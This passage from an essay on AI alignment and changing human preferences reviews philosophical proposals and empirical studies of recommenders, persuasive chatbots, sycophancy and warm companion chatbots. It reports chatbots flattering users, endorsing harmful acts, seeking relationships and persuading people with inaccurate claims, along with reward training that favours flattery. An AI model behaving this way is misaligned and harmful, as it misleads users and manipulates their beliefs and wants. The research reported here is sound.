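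Yudkowsky's proposal resembles Harsanyi's true preferences, but Harsanyi's informed person keeps her present tastes and experience, while Yudkowsky's has also developed as a person. This makes Yudkowsky's proposal less likely to lock people into their present mistakes. It also makes the result harder to determine, because people develop differently in different places. The villager's idealised self may still love the village after ten years of growing wiser there, but may not if she spends those years in the city.

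Yudkowsky could reply that the system should consider how she would wish to develop. She may want to become more patient and better informed without ceasing to care about the land. Her meta-preferences would then guide the process, as in Russell's proposal. This works if her wiser selves agree about how she should have developed. If they disagree, the requirement that wishes agree prevents the system from acting on those wishes. That seems a sensible limit on a powerful system, but it doesn't answer the villager's question.

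Serving wishes that nobody has yet is also risky. Carroll and colleagues note that the cognitive states people aspire to may be out of reach, and that their model leaves such states out. Regan's objection to satisfying true preferences is that a villager who will never become her wiser self might get little from a life designed for that self. A system that maximises a privileged reward may also still move the person away from the tastes it serves, as happened to Derek. So even after choosing the right tastes, the system's designers would have to decide whether the person must also keep them.

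### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that designers should align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, instead of looking for the right preferences to serve. These could be the standards of the task if the system has a narrow one, while for a general assistant they would describe what a good assistant does. In their view, everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate the standards.

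Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that a reward function can represent what people value. People construct preferences from reasons and values, and may have no settled way of trading one value against another. The villager may be able to say that the city offers better work and the village a stronger sense of belonging, yet have no basis for scoring one 3 and the other 7. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest models that leave some options unranked. With such a model, her assistant would not have to make up relative weights for work and belonging, and could ask her instead.

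A booking service that followed the standards of its task would sell the villager a train ticket without asking whether she will regret the journey. A general assistant would have broader duties. It should presumably tell her that most people who move come to prefer the city, help her find a room there if she asks, and not keep praising the city once she has decided to stay in the village. It can do this without knowing whether the 9 is better than the 7.

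This resembles Vanberg's choice individualism and Hédoin's view of paternalism, since both treat who may act as a separate question from which life is better.

Role standards have to be precise enough to use. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of AI assistants, the marking scheme for one part of the role deducts five points if an assistant directly presses a user to give up a value she has stated, and three if it uses subtler tactics, such as unsolicited counterarguments, to steer her away from it. It also deducts ten points for repeating a user's factual error as if it were true. An assistant that followed these rules would correct the villager if she thought that newcomers never make friends in the city, but would not argue with her belief that people should work their parents' land.

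*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use chatbots, draws a distinction close to the one between preference update and preference change. It does not count a conversation as distorting a user's values if the chatbot helped her put into words what she already valued, or if she adjusted her position after the chatbot corrected a factual mistake. The distinction can be hard to apply, because someone whose values a chatbot has changed may also say that it helped her see what she had always wanted.

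I find this reply the most useful for everyday advice, because most of what people need from an adviser does not depend on a theory of welfare. It is less useful when people dispute what the adviser's role is. Doctors have long had professional standards, yet Dworkin and Dresser still disagree about whether a good doctor would treat Margo. People negotiating standards for AI systems would have to settle similar cases, such as whether an assistant should keep Alice's first order or obey her second. They might agree on a procedure, such as letting her cancel the order after a day's delay. That agreement could be fair even if nobody knew whether the earlier or the later Alice was right about her own good.

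### Governing how preferences form

Standards for a single conversation may also miss what happens over years of use. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems inevitably help form people's preferences, so designers should govern this influence rather than try to eliminate it. They object that inaction always passes ParetoUD's test, so ParetoUD is likely to recommend doing nothing in many real situations.

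They assume that people have several layers of preferences, from passing wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values, and that all the layers change. They also assume that people form their preferences partly by interacting with tools and other people, and even by answering the questions used to find out what they prefer.

In Kanwal and Tran's model, the system tries to raise a person's true well-being over a whole period, though it can only estimate that well-being. It may consider only policies that satisfy certain constraints, which they call meta-preferences. They also separate what the system does from how its designers set up the interaction. In the landlord's case, the system might decide when to send the letter about the lease, while its designers would decide what happens if the villager doesn't reply.

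One constraint, inner coherence, limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences. If D measures the conflict at time t, the total

J = D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + …

must stay below a chosen limit, where γ is at most 1 and can give later conflict less weight. Kanwal and Tran give the example of someone who works to support his family but works so much that he neglects them. They would have him revise the goal of earning more so that it serves his family again. But the total would fall just as far if he stopped caring about his family. The villager's conflict between her love of the city and her belief about the land would also disappear if the assistant wore down the belief. The constraint needs an additional rule about which layer should give way.

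Another constraint, reflective endorsement, again relies on the later self's judgement. Looking back from the end of the period, the person must not be too dissatisfied with what happened. The villager meets this constraint if she moves, because by her city tastes the four years are worth 36 and staying would have been worth 16. A prisoner who has taken the drug also meets it.

Kanwal and Tran can answer that their constraint on bounded influence would rule out the drug. The constraint compares the person's average expected preferences under the system's policy with those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for a teaching system, a human tutor. It limits both the gap in any one period and the total across periods. If her tastes run from 0 for the village to 1 for the city, and she would otherwise have stayed at 0, then moving produces gaps of 0, 1, 1 and 1 over the four years,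 a total of 3.

Kanwal and Tran describe the limit on each period as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits how far her tastes are from the baseline, not how far they have moved since the previous period. If the limit is 0.3 and her tastes shift away from the baseline by 0.1 a year, they exceed it in the fourth year. I think the written version is better, because a limit on speed would do less to stop an assistant from leading her to the city by small steps.

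A more serious problem is that the measure compares only averages. Suppose that without the assistant her tastes would stay at 0.5, halfway between the village and the city. An assistant with an equal chance of moving them to 0 or to 1 would leave the average at 0.5, so the measured influence would be zero, even though the assistant was certain to move her tastes to one extreme or the other. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence would detect this because it compares the probabilities of whole histories of tastes, not only their averages.

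The remaining constraints are less controversial. Epistemic integrity means that the system must not, on average, make the beliefs that shape a person's preferences less accurate. This applies only to factual beliefs, not to moral disagreements. Empowerment means that the system should keep more of her options open the less certain it is about what she wants. If the assistant cannot tell whether the villager will like living in the city, it should advise her to rent out her house before considering selling it. Sugden would approve of this, and Russell's essay reports a similar result, in which a machine that knows nothing about people's preferences still acts to give them more options.

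Kanwal and Tran come closest to Elster, because they judge a preference partly by the process that produced it. They also share a difficulty with him. A baseline of no intervention accepts the preferences a person would otherwise have had, even though addiction or discrimination may have produced them. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this and say intervention may then be necessary to protect the person's agency. They do not claim their list of constraints is the only correct one, and they leave others to choose the limits and the baseline.

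Their constraints also cannot determine whether the village or the city is better for her. That depends on her true well-being, which they define to include both human flourishing and satisfied preferences. To estimate it over a life in which tastes change, the assistant would need the common scale that Harsanyi was looking for. The constraints can still exclude some ways of getting her to either place, and a designer can apply most of the constraints without such a scale.

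### An assistant with an old picture of its user

Limits on influence could go wrong in the opposite direction if they kept people as they are while the world around them changed. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this risk in a mathematical model that builds on Kanwal and Tran's work. Each person in the model has values V, and her assistant has an estimate of them, M. In each period the assistant updates its estimate by

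M(t + 1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t),

so a low λ means that its picture of her is out of date. Meanwhile the assistant pulls her values towards that picture by α(M − V). Experience pulls them towards the values E that best fit current conditions, by w(E − V). The model also includes the influence of neighbours and small random changes.

If we leave those two out and let E move by a steady amount v each period, the equations settle at a constant gap between the values that fit her surroundings and the values she has:

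E − V = (v/w)(1 + α/λ).

With v = 0.02 and w = 0.1, a person without an assistant lags behind by 0.2. An assistant with α = 0.3 and λ = 0.1 widens the gap to 0.8, while one that learns faster, with λ = 0.6, widens it only to 0.3. Tomašev and colleagues call this danger value lock-in and favour assistants that adapt. They support this partly with Pettigrew's argument for giving weight to future selves.

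The equations describe what would follow from certain assumptions, and are not evidence of how people behave. The model also assumes that at any time some set of values fits a person's surroundings best. This makes it easy to say when her values have fallen behind, but in the villager's case it assumes what needs to be shown, since village and city tastes each fit their own surroundings. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical claim here, and that people sometimes have a moral duty to resist the direction their society is taking.

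They also identify a "trust trap". In the model, the chance that someone uses her assistant depends only on how closely its picture of her matches her values, not on how well either fits the world. So if an assistant has held her to her old values, its picture will match them closely and she will keep using it.

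## What happens when AI systems learn from people who change

In the model of Tomašev and colleagues, an assistant always gets an accurate reading of its user's values, and its only possible error is learning them too slowly. Real AI systems have to infer what people value from choices, ratings and clicks, and people often answer the same question differently on different days. If a system also influences its users, it will later learn from answers it helped to produce.

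### How often people change their answers

When developers train a chatbot on people's choices between replies, they first build a reward model, which predicts the reply people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *Moral Change or Noise?* points out that developers usually leave the reward model unchanged during this training, and so assume that people's preferences stay the same.

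To test how steady such choices are, the researchers asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including the number of children who depended on the patient, the years of life a transplant would add, and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the features and patients so that participants would not remember them. The researchers planned five sessions, and the average gap between them was about two days. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and were included in the results. Of those, 132 completed all five.

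When asked about the same pair repeatedly, participants gave their less frequent answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair. Someone who answered the same question ten times by tossing a coin would do so about 38 per cent of the time, so the rate on the hardest pairs was just over half the rate expected from guessing.

Answers changed most when each patient had several advantages over the other. The researchers take this as a sign that the changes are not just random noise, but fixed values could produce the same pattern. In a standard model of choice, which the researchers also use, a person whose values put patient A ahead by d points chooses A with probability

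1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

This is 88 per cent if d is 2 and 62 per cent if d is 0.5, so she will change her answer more often in a close case, even if her values never change.

The researchers also examined whether participants changed how they decided. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions for 10,000 new pairs. If two models agree on a share p of the pairs and would agree on a share c by chance, their stability is

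(p − c)/(1 − c).

Models that agree on 80 per cent of pairs, when chance would give 50 per cent, score 0.6. Scores were lower when more time had passed between sessions, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

Some people drifted much more than others. The researchers split the 404 participants at the median on both measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of their models, and 153 were in the less stable half on both. These people considered many features and kept changing how much each one mattered. Programs trained on each participant's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the 147 people in the more stable half on both measures. With a language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points, though this model made more errors for every group.

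Some of that gap was inevitable, because inconsistent answers are hard to predict whatever causes them. But predictions for the unstable group also grew worse over time, which is more informative. When the researchers trained a program on one session and tested it on later ones, errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. A constant amount of random error would not cause this increase, so either these participants' values changed or they became less careful.

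### Tiredness or a considered change

The people whose answers were most stable changed in another way, relying more and more over the sessions on the feature that mattered most to them. Tiredness could explain this, since it takes less effort to compare patients on one feature than on eight. But people may also start with a complicated rule and discover, after many decisions, which consideration they really care about.

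Kanwal and Tran cite research that suggests a third explanation. After choosing between two options, people often come to value the chosen one more, especially if their preference was weak or uncertain beforehand. If that happened here, answering the questions produced part of the preference.

We cannot tell from choices alone which explanation is right. Suppose an assistant asks the villager ten times in a month whether she would rather live in the village or the city. She might say "village" five times and then "city" five times, or she might alternate. Both sequences get the same stability score because she gives each answer half the time. The order suggests that she changed her mind in the first case and wavered in the second. But even in the first case, we cannot tell whether she thought it over, grew tired of the question or gave in to the assistant's enthusiasm for the city.

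Engineers have methods for handling such data, but each assumes a cause for the inconsistency. If they give more weight to recent choices, the assistant will infer from the first sequence that the villager prefers the city, which amounts to judging by her present tastes. If they treat inconsistent answers as noise around a fixed preference, the assistant will infer that she is indifferent. This gives equal weight to all her selves in that month, although she may not have been indifferent on any day.

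Asking people for their reasons should help, but their accounts can be inaccurate too. Participants who completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The ratings matched the choices least well among people with the most stable answers, who named more features than they seemed to use. The two-day gap between sessions is slight evidence against tiredness as an explanation, because people had time to recover, but they could still have been bored with the study. A better test might be to show rested participants their earlier and later answers side by side and ask which they stand by.

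Participants who completed every session took a little over eight days on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about changes that take years. The participants were also laypeople judging what would be fair to imaginary strangers, and views about fairness may be more or less stable than tastes in how to live.

### What people watch and click

Russell worries that recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products people see, may change people to make their clicks more predictable. But a change in clicks is a change in behaviour, which can happen without a change in what people want.

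*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. The researchers chose the groups at random and showed each group more of one category, such as television series instead of films. This design can isolate the effect of recommendations on what people watch. But people often watch whatever they are shown, so extra viewing would not show that they had come to like series more. To test that, researchers would have to restore the usual recommendations and see whether the new habit lasted.

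Even a lasting change in behaviour may come from a change in the system instead of the person. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The recommender learned from what users did during the campaign and changed what it showed them. Users remained more engaged with the platform after the campaign ended, and the evidence suggests that the recommender's adaptation was a cause.

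The same could happen to the villager. If her assistant shows her city flats for a month because of a promotion, she may click on a few out of curiosity. The assistant may then keep showing her flats, and she may keep clicking. A designer who saw only the clicks might conclude that she had acquired city tastes.

There is little firm evidence about how recommendations affect tastes over years. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) explains that studies of real users tend to observe them for short periods. Simulations can explore other conditions, but their results depend on the researchers' assumptions, which may not hold for real people.

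### What people believe after talking to a chatbot

The evidence that chatbots change opinions is better, and some of it covers several months. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

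The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and AI systems in the same experiment moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In September 2026, the researchers asked participants from these three experiments about the same policies again, and 2,782 replied. For the conversations they could follow up, the effects compared with the control group were as follows.

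| | Right after the conversation | Five to ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 |

At the follow-up, about one seventh of the AI systems' effect remained, while the human persuaders' remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The follow-up was not part of the original plan, but the result suggests that one conversation with a persuasive AI usually has only a small lasting effect.

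Repeated conversations could have a larger effect than a single one. If each weekly conversation moved someone by 2 points, and 90 per cent of the accumulated shift lasted until the next, the total shift would approach 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 points. These figures are invented, and later conversations might have less effect than the first. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repetition sustains or increases the effect.

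It isn't obvious whether these people changed their beliefs or their preferences. Someone may support a policy because of what she thinks it will achieve, or because of what she wants it to achieve. The AI systems had instructions to persuade by giving information, and they made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to replies of human length and speed, the systems made only about 12 claims and were no more persuasive than coached debaters. Much of the effect therefore seems to have come from the amount of information.

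A person who changes her mind because of true information has learned something, and her preferences in the strict sense may not have changed. But inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. A villager who comes to favour the city because of false claims about its schools has not acquired city tastes, and on Harsanyi's view her informed preference may still be for the village.

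The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could keep it or give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI, a professional fundraiser or, in the control group, an AI that discussed something else. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much they gave, so there was no sign of a lasting wish to give more.

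In these experiments, the researchers instructed the AI to persuade people, but chatbots can also influence people by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on flattery, with 2,405 participants in total. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

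The first result concerns a belief and the second an intention, and neither shows a changed preference. A man may want to be fair to his sister throughout the conversation, but decide not to apologise because he now thinks he was fair. Cheng and colleagues measured these effects after a single interaction, so the effects may fade as quickly as those of persuasion. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the difference could come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves rather than the flattering one making them more certain.

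In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but flattery affected their judgements just as much. So if Colburn is right that influence undermines autonomy when it works only while hidden, labelling a reply as AI-generated may not be enough. People might need to know that the chatbot would have taken their side whatever they had done.

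### What people want after a month with a chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on changed preferences. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotion and expressed interest in a relationship with the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later.

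At first, people rated the warmer chatbots 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had grown less interested in the warm chatbots and more interested in the cold ones. Yet those with warm chatbots had become more attached to them. Over the month, the sadness they reported when conversations ended averaged 6 points higher. At the end of the month, their intention to seek AI companionship in future was also about 6 points stronger, after adjusting for their answers at the start. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this intention a month later.

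Some of these people may have discovered that they had always liked this sort of company, which would be a preference update. If so, we would expect them to want more of it because they enjoyed it. But Kirk and colleagues classified 23 per cent of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, and this pattern was more common with warm chatbots. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern.

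This is some evidence of preference change, but it is not conclusive. The researchers' classification measured wanting by sadness when conversations ended, and people can be sad that something is over without preferring it to the alternatives. Sadness also rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Wanting and liking rose together in a larger group (45 per cent). Because the trial ended after four weeks, nobody knows whether the stronger interest in AI companions lasted.

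The researchers also looked for a behavioural sign of attachment by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot. After the month of conversations, 44 per cent did so. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high in this group as among people who had talked to a chatbot once, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials. Within the longer trial, the warmer chatbots as a group did not receive significantly more goodbyes than the colder ones, though moderately warm ones received the most.

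Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The estimate for emotional health was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, so a large benefit or harm to the average participant over four weeks is unlikely. Participants who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that they missed a benefit rather than being directly harmed, but participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

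After a month, users of warm chatbots also agreed more that AI is actually conscious, by about 5 points out of 100, although most participants still thought it was not. A single conversation produced no such change. Someone who wants a chatbot's company partly because she believes it has feelings might want it less if she stopped believing that, so the trial cannot fully separate changed wants from changed beliefs.

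Suppose the villager talks to a warm chatbot every evening for a month and comes to want its company. Taking it away would make her worse off by her new tastes, but she would have lost little by her old ones. The health measures do not help us choose between these judgements, since warmth left the average user neither better nor worse off. But they measure something that matters to her under both sets of tastes, whereas her wish to keep talking to the chatbot reflects only the new ones.

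### What developers reward

The ratings companies use to train chatbots usually follow a single exchange, so they record what the user thinks a few minutes after the chatbot has influenced her, not what she will think next month. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than critical ones and were more willing to use the flattering chatbot again. This supports Carroll and colleagues' warning that training on such ratings can reward flattery.

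Tests of real products show the behaviour expected from such training. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 chatbots requests for advice, descriptions of harmful acts and accounts of personal disputes, and found that the chatbots endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In disputes where readers of an internet forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the chatbots took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by nearly 1 point a year on a ten-point scale, as scored by another AI model. Newer models may behave differently.

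One remedy is to ask users for their ratings later. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a developer who asked after the first conversation would have put the lasting appeal of warmth at 11 points instead of 4. But the warm chatbots were still ahead after a month. The chatbot has also had longer to change the user by the time of a delayed rating, so the rating has the same weakness as any appeal to later approval.

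Some developers let users choose between a warm and a businesslike personality. This respects a user's present tastes and leaves the decision to her. But she may think she is choosing only a tone of voice, when her choice could affect what she wants and believes a month later. If the developer told her about results like these before she chose, she could take her later self into account.

Cheng and colleagues want developers to train for long-term outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction, and suggest that regulators require tests for flattery before a chatbot is released. Choosing which outcomes to count again means choosing a perspective. Counting how often people return would favour the wants the chatbot has created. Like the capability approach, a measure of health or the state of people's friendships would apply a standard that does not change with those wants, but someone would have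 to decide how much each outcome matters.

A requirement of accuracy is easier to defend. Pettigrew argues that all of a person's selves want accurate beliefs, so neither the villager nor the city dweller she might become has a reason to want false claims about the city. But users cannot enforce accuracy by themselves. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, listeners were about as likely to feel that a persuader had made things up whether much or little of what it said was false. The villager's assistant could therefore mislead her about the city and still get a good rating for honesty.
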